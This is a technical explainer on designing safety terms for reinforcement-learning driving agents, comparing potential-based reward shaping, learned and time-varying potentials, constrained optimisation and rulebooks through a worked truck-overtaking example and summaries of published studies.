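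None of these experiments tested a TTC potential in traffic. Their results suggest that one could speed up learning or have no effect, and they give no reason to expect fewer crashes during training. A designer who tries one should use more than five pairs of runs and record crashes as well as the base return, because the number of crashes during training can't be inferred from the final policy.

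## What if the term depends on actions, history or training time?

The rewritten time-to-collision (TTC) term preserves the optimal policy because its potential gives each state a single number. Some other terms that designers use can give the same state different values. TTC along the car's planned path depends on the plan, and the lowest TTC so far depends on what happened earlier in the drive. If the designer changes a penalty's weight during training, the penalty for a given state changes too.

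### Adding the missing information to the state

The simplest way to handle a history-dependent term is to add the history to the state. Let m be the lowest TTC so far in the drive, capped at 3 s. The old m and the new TTC determine the new m, so the enlarged state is still Markov, and Φ = −(3 − m) is an ordinary potential.

In the overtake traced earlier, TTC falls to 2.4 s and then to 1.5 s before it recovers. With γ = 0.99, the car loses 0.594 and then 0.885 points as m falls, the same as with the earlier potential. But m stays at 1.5 s when TTC recovers, so the car gets only 0.015 points per second until the drive ends, when it gets 1.5 points. The discounted total is again zero.

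If the car overtakes at the start of a 20 s drive and its TTC dips once to 1.5 s, a plain penalty of 3 − m points per second would subtract about 29 points, compared with 4.2 for the penalty on the current TTC. The return from overtaking would then be about −50, well below the return from following.

With the potential-based term, the best action does not depend on m, so the policy can ignore it, although the critic needs it to predict the shaped return accurately. Suppose the designer instead penalizes the worst moment of each drive by subtracting 3 − m from the base reward at the end. A car whose time-to-collision has already dropped to 1.5 s loses nothing more if it drops to 1.5 s again, so the best action depends on m and the policy needs m as an input.

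The same remedy works for a planned path if the agent makes several plans per drive. The program stores the latest plan in the state and calculates the potential from the lowest TTC along it. The agent then immediately loses 1.485 points when it chooses a plan whose TTC falls to 1.5 s, and gains 1.5 points when it replaces that plan with a clear one.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the action an argument of the potential instead:

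F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state, so the program can calculate the reward only after the agent chooses a′. The potentials still cancel along a path, but they leave −Φ(s₀, a₀), which now depends on the first action. The shaped value of an action is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so subtracting Φ can change which action has the highest value.

Suppose braking has a base value of −22 and holding speed has a base value of −23. Braking keeps the time-to-collision above 3 s, so its potential is 0, while holding speed lets it fall to 1.5 s, which gives a potential of −1.5. Subtracting these potentials gives shaped values of −22 for braking and −23 + 1.5 = −21.5 for holding speed. The safety term therefore causes an agent that picks the highest shaped value to hold its speed, which is the more dangerous action.

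The agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is its estimate of the shaped value. The sums are again −22 and −23, so it brakes. In Q-learning, the update must use the same rule to select the next action. The potential still guides early learning, because when all the estimates are zero, the agent chooses the action with the highest potential, which here is braking.

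PPO does not choose actions by comparing Q-values, so a designer using it would have to add Φ(s, a) to the estimated advantage of each action instead. Without this correction, the term is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. For PPO, storing the plan in the state is simpler.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to start with a weak TTC potential and strengthen it later. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is harmless if the program uses each state's potential from the time the car was in that state:

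F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The intermediate potentials then cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s₀, t₀), which does not depend on the action. The usual rule for terminal states still applies.

Suppose the potential is −1 when the car reaches a TTC of 1.5 s, and the designer raises the weight by 50% before the next step. Without discounting, the car loses 1 point on reaching this state and should get 1 point back when the road clears. If the program recalculates the old potential with the new weight, the car gets back 1.5 points, a net gain of half a point for having been in danger. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids this error.

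Devlin and Kudenko tested the result in a maze with potentials that never stopped changing. In one version, every state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 runs, both kinds of agent still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, although they took longer to learn it than agents without shaping.

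Both random potentials had a fixed average in each state, so to a learner that averages over many visits they resemble a fixed potential with noise. The experiment therefore doesn't test a TTC weight that rises steadily, although the proof covers that case.

In another experiment with random potentials, two agents had to coordinate to get the highest reward. Without shaping, they learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. With either of two random potentials, they learned it more often and never settled on an outcome that was not an equilibrium of the original game. The potentials therefore affected which equilibrium the agents reached.

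Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the buffer holds shaping rewards from several versions of the potential, the potentials may not cancel between one stored step and the next. Storing the base reward separately and recalculating the shaping term whenever the potential changes fixes this. Bahrpeyma lists the problem alongside reward normalisation.

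*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) does this with a potential learned during training. A small vision-language model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to a described goal. A second network learns a score from these choices. The score is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplied by 0.9 to give the potential. Terminal states have a potential of zero, so shaping subtracts up to 0.9 when the agent reaches the goal. The goal is worth 1 point, so the agent still gets a positive reward.

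The method sped up learning on simulated robot-arm tasks. Müller and Kudenko argue that wrong judgements can only reduce the speedup, whereas they could change the optimal policy if the score were used as the reward. But a valid potential can make learning slower than no shaping, as it did in the grid world with a wall.

A driving version could compare two images by how close each looks to a crash. A single image does not show closing speed, so the resulting potential would probably resemble distance more than TTC. It would still preserve the optimal policy if the program calculated it correctly.

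### Learning a potential from a plain penalty

Some designers would prefer to write an ordinary penalty and let the program find a potential for it. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a method for any added reward R†. While the agent learns to drive, a second value function Φ(s, a) learns from −R† by moving towards

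−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

The shaping term is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), computed at each step from the latest estimates of Φ. Once Φ has converged, its Bellman equation makes the average shaping reward equal to R†.

For a TTC penalty, Φ is the expected total of future penalties. In the truck example, with a penalty of 3 points per second and no discounting, Φ is 12 when the car begins its four seconds of low TTC, then falls to 9, 6, 3 and 0. The shaping reward is therefore −3 in each of those seconds, the same as the plain penalty. The total of −12 does not cancel, because Φ depends on the action and is 12 for overtaking but 0 for following.

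As with any action-dependent potential, the agent has to add the current Φ back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that it should add the initial Φ, which would make the correction unnecessary if Φ started at zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found that the initial Φ is correct only for the first state and action the agent encounters.

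With the current Φ, the corrected values are −33 + 12 = −21 for overtaking and −30 for following, so the agent correctly overtakes. Without the correction, it compares −33 with −30 and follows. Once Φ has converged, the uncorrected method therefore has the same effect on the objective as the plain penalty.

The original experiments did not reveal this because they used only helpful advice, such as a bonus for moving towards the goal in a grid. Behboudian and colleagues used a four-cell grid and rewarded moves away from the goal. The uncorrected agents never learned the optimal policy, even with more exploration, while the corrected ones did.

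With good advice, however, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without advice. Φ keeps changing, so the value the agent adds back differs from the earlier values that shaped its rewards. Positive advice pushes Φ down over time, and adding back the newer, lower value discourages the advised action. A TTC penalty would push Φ up for dangerous actions, so by the same reasoning the correction could make them look too attractive until Φ stops changing.

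Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the base reward only and learns Φ from −R† as before. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent chooses actions using only the base value.

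In the truck example, overtaking scores −21 − 12ξ and following scores −30, so the agent switches to overtaking when ξ falls below 0.75. With C = 100, this happens after about 26 episodes, provided both value functions are accurate by then.

In experiments by Behboudian and colleagues, PIES learned the optimal policy despite bad advice, and good advice sped up its learning. It also learned faster than an unshaped agent in a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. But in the small grid, the best C was 5 with bad advice and 50 with good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good a TTC penalty is as advice will therefore have trouble choosing C.

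### Paying the penalties back later

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents PBIM, a method that does not need a second value function. PBIM gives the agent the added reward as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all the accumulated added reward, adjusted for discounting, so that the added reward totals zero under every policy.

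With a plain TTC penalty, the last step therefore returns the lost points. Suppose the car loses 0.6, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 points in the first four seconds of a 20 s drive. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, it gets back

0.6/0.99¹⁹ + 1.5/0.99¹⁸ + 1.2/0.99¹⁷ + 0.9/0.99¹⁶ ≈ 5.0 points

The car gets back more than the 4.2 points it lost, because the points are returned later. This happens whether the drive ends in an arrival or a crash.

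For the proof to hold, the added reward can depend on current and past actions but not on future ones. The method therefore works for TTC along the plan just chosen and for the lowest TTC so far. The method does not cover a penalty that the designer assigns afterwards, for example to every action in the three seconds before a near miss, because later braking or steering affects whether the near miss happens.

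A TTC penalty is never positive, so the correction that cancels the accumulated penalties on the last step is never negative. This may teach an untrained agent that states near the end of an episode are good, including those just before a crash. Forbes and colleagues describe the same problem with the opposite sign for exploration bonuses. They reduce it by subtracting a running average of the added reward at every step before the last, which brings the expected correction to zero.

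The tests of this adjustment used exploration bonuses in small grid worlds. In a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, the adjusted method learned faster than the ordinary bonus in two of three settings, and the unadjusted method failed in both of those. In the setting where the bonus distorted the optimal policy most often, the adjusted method converged after 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for the ordinary bonus.

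Long drives also make penalties harder to cancel at the end. A five-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 3,000 steps. To cancel a penalty from the first step, the program would have to add it back multiplied by more than ten trillion at γ = 0.99, or by about 20 at γ = 0.999. The critic also can't predict this correction accurately unless its input includes the accumulated total.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extended the method so that it can cancel added rewards earlier. In one version, the program cancels each added reward after D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. With D = 50, ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, it cancels a TTC penalty five seconds later by adding back about 1.65 times the penalty, however much longer the drive lasts. Some versions with earlier cancellation outperformed both PBIM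 and the ordinary bonus in the same kinds of grid world.

These results did not carry over to a harder task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, a 2025 paper by the same group, tested PBIM, the version with delayed repayment and PIES on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare. None of the three did better than an ordinary exploration bonus.

The paper's own method, ADOPS, did. It uses one critic for the base return and one for the added return, and it changes the added reward only where that reward would alter which actions are best. The truck example shows how this works if each manoeuvre counts as one decision with its whole penalty charged at once:

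- At 2 points per second, overtaking returns −29 and following −30. The order is correct, so ADOPS changes nothing.
- At 3 points per second, overtaking returns −33 and following −30. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 3 points from following, which puts it just below overtaking.

ADOPS allows the total added reward to differ between policies, so its terms need not be potential-based. This is consistent with the converse of the 1999 theorem, which covers only terms the designer fixes without knowing the base reward, because ADOPS adjusts its terms to the base values.

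The exact guarantee requires the true optimal values, but a program has only the critics' estimates. In driving, these estimates must include the risk of rare crashes. If the base critic's training data don't yet include an overtaking crash, its estimate of the value of overtaking may be too high, and ADOPS would then penalize following to preserve a preference for overtaking that may be wrong.

### Reducing a TTC penalty or raising a crash penalty

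A designer can also keep the plain penalty and gradually reduce its weight to zero during training. The final objective is then the base reward, whatever the penalty depends on, but the agent may still not reach the optimal policy for that reward.

Suppose the TTC penalty falls evenly from 3 points per second to zero over a million training steps. Overtaking becomes the better policy again when the penalty drops below 2.25, after 250,000 steps. By then, the agent may have learned to follow almost every time. If it overtakes in one encounter out of 1,000, it will overtake only about ten times in the next 10,000 encounters, which may be too few to change what it has learned before training ends. The designer should therefore finish reducing the penalty well before training ends and make sure the agent still tries overtaking.

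A potential-based term doesn't need such a schedule, because the optimal policy is the same at every weight.

Knox and colleagues propose the opposite schedule for the crash penalty. Training starts with a smaller penalty than the one in the true reward, and the penalty rises to its full value as the agent improves. They regard the difference as temporary shaping, since training ends on the true objective. They did not test the idea.

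The truck example shows why starting with a smaller crash penalty might help. Suppose an agent crashes ten seconds into half of its drives and completes the rest in 20 s. With the full penalty of 1,000 points, its average return is −515, which is worse than the −300 it gets for parking for 300 s. With a penalty of 200 points, driving returns −115 on average, so the agent has a reason to keep practising. Once it crashes in fewer than about 28% of drives, driving beats parking even at the full penalty. The starting penalty must still be large enough that crashing at once is worse than finishing the drive.

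Under this schedule, the agent can also learn bad habits, such as following too closely while the crash penalty is small. But an agent with risky habits keeps crashing, and the growing penalty gives it a reason to change, whereas an agent that has stopped overtaking gets almost no new evidence about overtaking. Both agents correct their habits slowly when the relevant events are rare, so the designer should also train for long enough at the full crash penalty.

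### Comparing the remedies

When the term uses the lowest TTC so far or the TTC along a plan, adding the missing information to the state usually requires the fewest changes to the training program. The other methods are more useful when the designer can't summarize the history in a few numbers or wants to keep an existing penalty unchanged.

| Remedy | Requirements | Guarantee | Main ways it can fail |
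|---|---|---|---|
| Add the history or plan to the state | A compact summary of what the term depends on | Same optimal policy throughout training | The critic lacks the added information |
| Action-dependent potential | Corrected action choice | Same optimal policy if the agent adds Φ back | Without the correction, dangerous actions can look better |
| Time-varying potential | Each potential taken when the car was in that state | Same optimal policy throughout training | Recalculated old potentials, outdated rewards in a replay buffer |
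| Potential learned from a penalty, Harutyunyan and colleagues | A second value function | None as published; same optimal policy with the current Φ added back | The corrected version can slow learning |
| PIES | Q-values and a second value function | Base objective once the weight reaches zero | The weight falls too fast to help or too slowly to recover |
| Repayment at the end, Forbes and colleagues | Episodes that end, no dependence on future actions | Same optimal policy throughout training | Huge repayments after long drives |
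| Repayment after D steps, Forbes and colleagues | The same, plus a choice of D | Same optimal policy throughout training | The critic cannot see which repayments are due |
| ADOPS | Separate critics for base and added returns | Same optimal policy if the values are exact | Wrong estimates of rare crash risks |
| Plain penalty reduced to zero | A schedule that ends early enough | Base objective at the end | The agent keeps avoiding overtaking |
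| Crash penalty raised to its true value, Knox and colleagues | A true penalty fixed in advance | Base objective at the end | Risky habits from early training persist |

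## Should a safety term preserve the optimal policy at all?

Every remedy so far preserves the best policy under the base reward. But a designer may add a time-to-collision (TTC) term because that policy drives too close to other vehicles and they want one that keeps larger margins. Whether the term should preserve the optimal policy depends on its purpose and on how much the designer trusts the base reward and the simulator.

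### Rewarding outcomes instead of proxies

The main argument for invariance is that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them. Knox and colleagues take this advice from the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning. Crashes and late arrivals are outcomes, but a TTC of 2 s is not, because the driver usually brakes or steers and avoids a crash.

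Low TTC is correlated with crashes, but training an agent to avoid it can weaken that correlation. The car that follows the truck at 3 m never has a low TTC in normal driving, yet it crashes as often as the car that overtakes. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

They also consider the objection that genuine objectives conflict too. A penalty for fuel use, for example, could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. But if the weights are right, the agent saves fuel only where this raises the total value of the drive. With a proxy, the agent can gain reward while the total value falls, as happens behind the truck with a penalty of 3 points per second.

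Some experience with driving agents supports this view. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tried TTC and a risk field around the car as safety costs. Both sped up early learning, but the final agents were worse than agents trained with costs only for events such as collisions and leaving the road. Li and colleagues suspect that such measures cover only some kinds of danger and so restrict what the agent explores. They give no figures for these trials, so the size of the effect is unknown.

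### What an invariant term cannot do

An invariant term cannot make the optimal policy safer than it is under the base reward. The survey by Knox and colleagues showed that many published driving rewards permit far more crashes than the public would accept, and adding a potential-based term does not fix this. Defenders of invariance can reply that the designer should correct the base reward. In the truck example, raising the crash penalty from 1,000 points to 100,000 would lower the return from overtaking to about −120, so the car would follow the truck instead. This correction makes explicit how bad the designer considers a crash, which a TTC penalty does not.

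Another objection is that near misses can be harmful in themselves. Knox and colleagues describe passengers frightened by a driver who brakes later than they would like, even though the situation turns out to be safe. A crash penalty doesn't account for that fear. But if the fear matters, it is an outcome and belongs in the base reward, and a policy-invariant safety term would then preserve its effect on the optimal policy. TTC may also be a poor measure of the fear, since the passengers are afraid that the driver hasn't noticed the need to slow down. Knox and colleagues suggest using surveys or records of whether passengers use the service again.

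The problem is harder when the simulator understates the risk. Suppose one overtaking attempt in 1,000 ends in a crash in the simulator, but one in 50 does on the road. At the road's crash rate, following is about 10 points better than overtaking, but the agent can't learn this from the simulator. A larger crash penalty would help only if the designer happened to raise it by enough. If the simulated truck never brakes hard, even an enormous crash penalty won't discourage the car from following it at 3 m. A penalty on short headway would discourage this whether or not crashes occur in the simulator.

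The designer could instead improve the simulator or vary its uncertain settings during training. Simulated traffic can also be more dangerous than real traffic. In the SMARTS simulator that Li and colleagues used, other vehicles change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes some collisions very hard to avoid. A TTC penalty there might add caution to a policy that is already too cautious for real traffic. Still, the best reason to want a term that changes the optimal policy is that a larger margin can protect against several simulator errors at once when designers don't know about them and so cannot correct them.

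### Wider margins for a robot arm

Hao tested this reasoning on the simulated robot arm that reaches past two pillars without seeing them. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in testing, so the arm trained on a smaller hazard than it later faced, as a driving policy trained in a simulator might. Some agents trained with the plain penalty for being within 8 cm of a pillar, and others with only a penalty for collisions. Hao also raised the collision penalty to 25 and 50 times its original value.

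The table gives the smallest clearance at the training radius and the share of test episodes in which the arm reached the goal without a collision.

| Reward | Clearance | Success, 30 mm pillars | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
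| Collision penalty 0.2 and proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

With the original collision penalty, the proximity penalty made no significant difference at the pillar radius used in training. It helped only when the pillars were larger than those in training. The arm kept the same path, and the extra clearance was wide enough for the larger pillars. Results were similar with two other learning algorithms and with agents that could see the pillars.

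The margin lengthened the average path by about 19%, from 0.48 to 0.57 m, and the arm failed to reach 5.7% of its goals at the training radius. Halving the weight reduced the clearance to 25 mm, and the arm hit the largest pillars in 43% of episodes. Doubling the weight raised the clearance to 68 mm, but three of ten training runs never learned to reach the goal reliably.

A potential-based version of the penalty would have left the optimal path close to the pillars, although Hao did not train an agent with one. The comparison with larger collision penalties is less conclusive. Collisions did not end the episode, and the arm could pass through a pillar, so at the original penalty of 0.2 points per step a collision could reduce the return less than a detour. Hao chose this setup because agents without the proximity penalty collided in every episode when collisions ended the episode. Hao also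 deliberately kept the pillar radius fixed in training. Varying it might have produced a margin without any proximity penalty, but Hao did not test this.

### Pricing low TTC openly

A designer who wants larger margins can put the TTC penalty in the base reward and justify its weight. Adding potential-based shaping terms then leaves the optimal policy for that reward unchanged. Designers should state whether a penalty is part of the objective or only a training aid. *How to Brake?*, for example, penalizes collisions in proportion to relative speed, which measures an outcome, and adds a TTC and distance penalty as a training aid. Both are plain penalties, so the agent is trained to optimize both.

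If the penalty is meant to account for crashes that the simulator misses, its weight should come from an estimate of how often they occur. In the truck example, a crash lowers the return by about 990 points. If the simulator misses one crash per 1,000 seconds of low TTC, the penalty should be about 1 point per second. Overtaking then has a return of −25 and remains the better policy. A penalty of 3 points per second would make sense only if the simulator missed about one crash per 330 seconds of low TTC. The estimate should exclude crashes that the simulator produces, because the crash penalty already accounts for them.

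If the reason is discomfort, the designer needs to decide how much travel time avoiding it is worth. The truck reward subtracts 1 point per second of travel, so a weight of 2 means that passengers would accept arriving two seconds later to avoid one second of low TTC. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every part of a driving reward in money, based on what people would pay for each outcome. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If an hour of travel time is worth $20, a statistical life is worth about 2 billion seconds of travel, so the penalty for a fatal crash in the truck example would be about 2 billion points instead of 1,000.

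Setting different penalties for different unsafe events can have side effects. When Li and colleagues set a smaller penalty for leaving the road than for a collision, the agent drove off the road instead of learning to avoid the collision. Their final design used the same penalty for all the unsafe events.

### Limiting low TTC

The designer can set a limit on unsafe behavior instead of adding a penalty to the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a reward and a separate cost. It seeks the highest expected return among the policies whose expected total cost is at most the limit d.

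In the truck example, let the cost be the number of seconds with a TTC below 3 s, and let d be 2. Overtaking has a cost of 4 and following has a cost of 0. A car that overtakes with probability q therefore has an expected cost of 4q and an expected return of

−21q − 30(1 − q) = −30 + 9q

The limit allows q up to one half, so the best policy overtakes half the time and returns −25.5.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximizes

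return − λ × (cost − 2)

With this formula, overtaking scores −21 − 2λ and following scores −30 + 2λ. The right multiplier minimizes the higher of these two scores. This happens at λ = 2.25, where both equal −25.5. The multiplier is also the gain in the best return per extra second allowed, so raising the limit from 2 s to 3 s would raise the best return by 2.25 points, to −23.25.

This matches the critical weight derived earlier for the plain penalty because a policy that is optimal with a penalty of w points per second is also the best policy under a limit equal to its own low-TTC time. Any policy with no more low-TTC time would incur no more penalty, so if it had a higher base return, it would also have a higher penalized return, and the first policy would not be optimal. Setting w = 2 in effect allows 4 s of low TTC per overtake, and setting w = 3 allows none. The designer chooses the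 weight rather than the limit, and may discover the limit only after training.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticize fixed penalties throughout deep learning for this reason. A penalty's weight only indirectly determines how well a model meets a safety requirement, so a team can relax it by lowering the weight, and the change looks like routine tuning. If the requirement is a stated limit, others can check whether the model meets it. Finding the right weight can also take many training runs. In one of their examples, finding a penalty that set half of a network's parameters to zero took seven full runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences, which would include a mild preference against close following.

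In the truck example, no fixed weight reliably produces the 2 s policy. The car always overtakes if the weight is below 2.25 and always follows if it is above. At exactly 2.25, every mixture of overtaking and following is equally good, so the reward doesn't favour the one that meets the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a task where an agent must divide its time between three places. The optimal policy chooses at random between two actions in each place, and no fixed weighting of the rewards makes the agent learn it.

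Their solution is to make the multiplier λ part of the state and keep updating it after training. Suppose λ starts at zero and the car adds 0.1 × (low-TTC seconds − 2) to it after every truck. The car overtakes the first 12 trucks, which raises λ to 2.4. It follows the next one, which lowers λ to 2.2, and from then on it overtakes every second truck. The average approaches 2 s of low TTC per truck, as required. If the updates stopped, the car would always overtake or always follow, depending on the last value of λ.

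The car follows the strange policy of overtaking every second truck regardless of traffic because it has only two options. If it can also pull out earlier, which returns −22 with 2 s of low TTC, it can meet the limit every time and lose only 1 point compared with the original overtake. Any fixed weight between 0.5 and 4 would then also work.

A limit on an average does not restrict any single drive. If the car overtakes every second truck, half of the encounters still have 4 s of low TTC. A limit on TTC also misses risks that TTC does not measure, such as following too closely. A car that overtakes half the time and otherwise follows at 3 m meets the limit and has a return of about −25.1, which is higher than the intended policy's return.

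### Constrained learning in driving

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) avoids that blind spot by using time headway as the cost for a car that changes lanes:

cost = max(0, 1 − gap/(T × speed))

T is the shortest headway that counts as safe. If T is 2 s, a car following 3 m behind a truck at 15 m/s has a cost of 0.9 per step, and one following 30 m behind has a cost of zero.

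Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, object to judging safety from the present moment alone, as TTC thresholds do, because a car on a slippery road can be clear of an obstacle but already unable to avoid it. They base the cost on an estimate of whether any steering and braking could keep the car clear of obstacles and stop it from skidding out of control over the next few moments, despite disturbances. They learned the estimate from recordings of extreme driving and adjusted the multiplier during training. In simulation and with a real vehicle, the method reached the goal more often than the methods they compared it with and kept larger safety margins.

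A single multiplier applies the same weight to every encounter, although the critical weight differs between encounters. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) instead learns a multiplier for each state. The multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite where the car is at the edge of the constraint, and very large where no action can satisfy it. This suits a designer who wants a limit to hold in every situation instead of on average.

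Li and colleagues report the most detailed results, although their final design limits unsafe events rather than TTC. One of their three scenarios resembles the truck example, with a slow vehicle ahead on a two-lane highway. The agent earned reward for distance and for reaching the goal. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side each had a cost of 10. The limit on the expected cost was 0.01 per drive, or about one such event in 1,000 drives.

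| Method | Collisions when overtaking | Timeouts when overtaking | Collisions at an intersection | Collisions at a T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COX-Q, Li and colleagues | 99 | 0 | 12 | 21 |
| ORAC, modified | 97 | 887 | 18 | 28 |
| CAL | 186 | 1 | 23 | 36 |
| SACLag | 194 | 2 | 33 | 55 |
| CPPOPID | 331 | 0 | 183 | 195 |

Each number is out of 2,000 test drives. The top two methods had almost the same number of collisions when overtaking, but one of them ran out of time in 44% of its drives. A safety limit, like a penalty, can therefore keep an agent from completing its task.

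None of the methods met the limit. Even COX-Q had an unsafe event in about one of every 19 overtaking drives. Li and colleagues chose a limit that the agents would exceed during training, to push the cost as low as possible, so the experiment doesn't test how well the methods meet a realistic limit. They also trained each method only once. Even so, writing a requirement as a constraint does not ensure that an agent satisfies it, so the designer still has to measure the cost after training.

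### Ranking safety above progress

A designer who doesn't want any gain in speed to make up for a loss of safety can rank the objectives. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) developed this approach for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule scores how badly a possible course of events breaks it. The score could be the time spent above the limit for a speed rule, or the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies for a rule against harming them. The rulebook orders the rules by priority. If the order is complete, the car compares two options by the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and ignores all lower rules.

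Censi and colleagues give an example with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and keep its distance. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest, with clearance and lane keeping in between. The car crosses the boundary if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and squeezes past if it ranks below. In both cases, a distance requirement can make the path longer but cannot make the car stop for good, whereas a bonus for each safe second rewards parking.

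If avoiding low TTC ranks above reducing travel time, the car always stays behind the truck, even if it has to follow for an hour to avoid one second of low TTC. A penalty of 3 points per second also keeps the car behind the truck in the original example, but with that penalty it would overtake if following took more than 33 s.

Ranking safety first causes a further problem when the agent compares crash probabilities. Almost any real drive has some risk, so if the lowest crash probability always comes first, the car should stay parked. The designer can treat all risks below some threshold as equal, but must then justify that threshold too.

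An advantage of rulebooks is that the car can always choose an option, even when every option breaks a rule. If another driver cuts in and every option leads to low TTC, no policy can meet a strict limit of zero on low TTC, and the limit alone doesn't determine what the car should do. In the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, no situation counts as infeasible, so the car chooses the option that breaks the highest-ranked rules the least.

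### Shaping with several objectives

After choosing a limit or a ranking, the designer can still use potential-based terms to speed up learning. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) proves that such terms do not alter the Pareto front, for one agent or for several. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If the objectives in the truck example are to reduce travel time and low TTC, then overtaking, pulling out early and following are all on the front, but following in the same way and arriving five seconds later is not.

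As with a single reward, the term shifts an objective by the same amount for every policy. It therefore doesn't change which policies are best when objectives are ranked, provided the ranking compares expected returns.

The guarantee also holds for a constrained problem. Shaping the reward does not change any policy's cost, so the same policies meet the limit, and their returns stay in the same order. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses this result to separate the two purposes of a safety term, writing safety requirements as constraints and putting only the target and comfort requirements into the HPRS potential. The conditions on γ and terminal states still apply.

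A designer can also shape the cost, for example to help the agent learn which states lead to low TTC, but must then adjust the limit to match. If the potential is 1 at the start of every drive and 0 at the end, the shaping term lowers every policy's undiscounted cost by 1. A limit of 2 s must then become 1 s. Otherwise, the agent could have 3 s of low TTC per drive and still appear to meet the 2 s limit.
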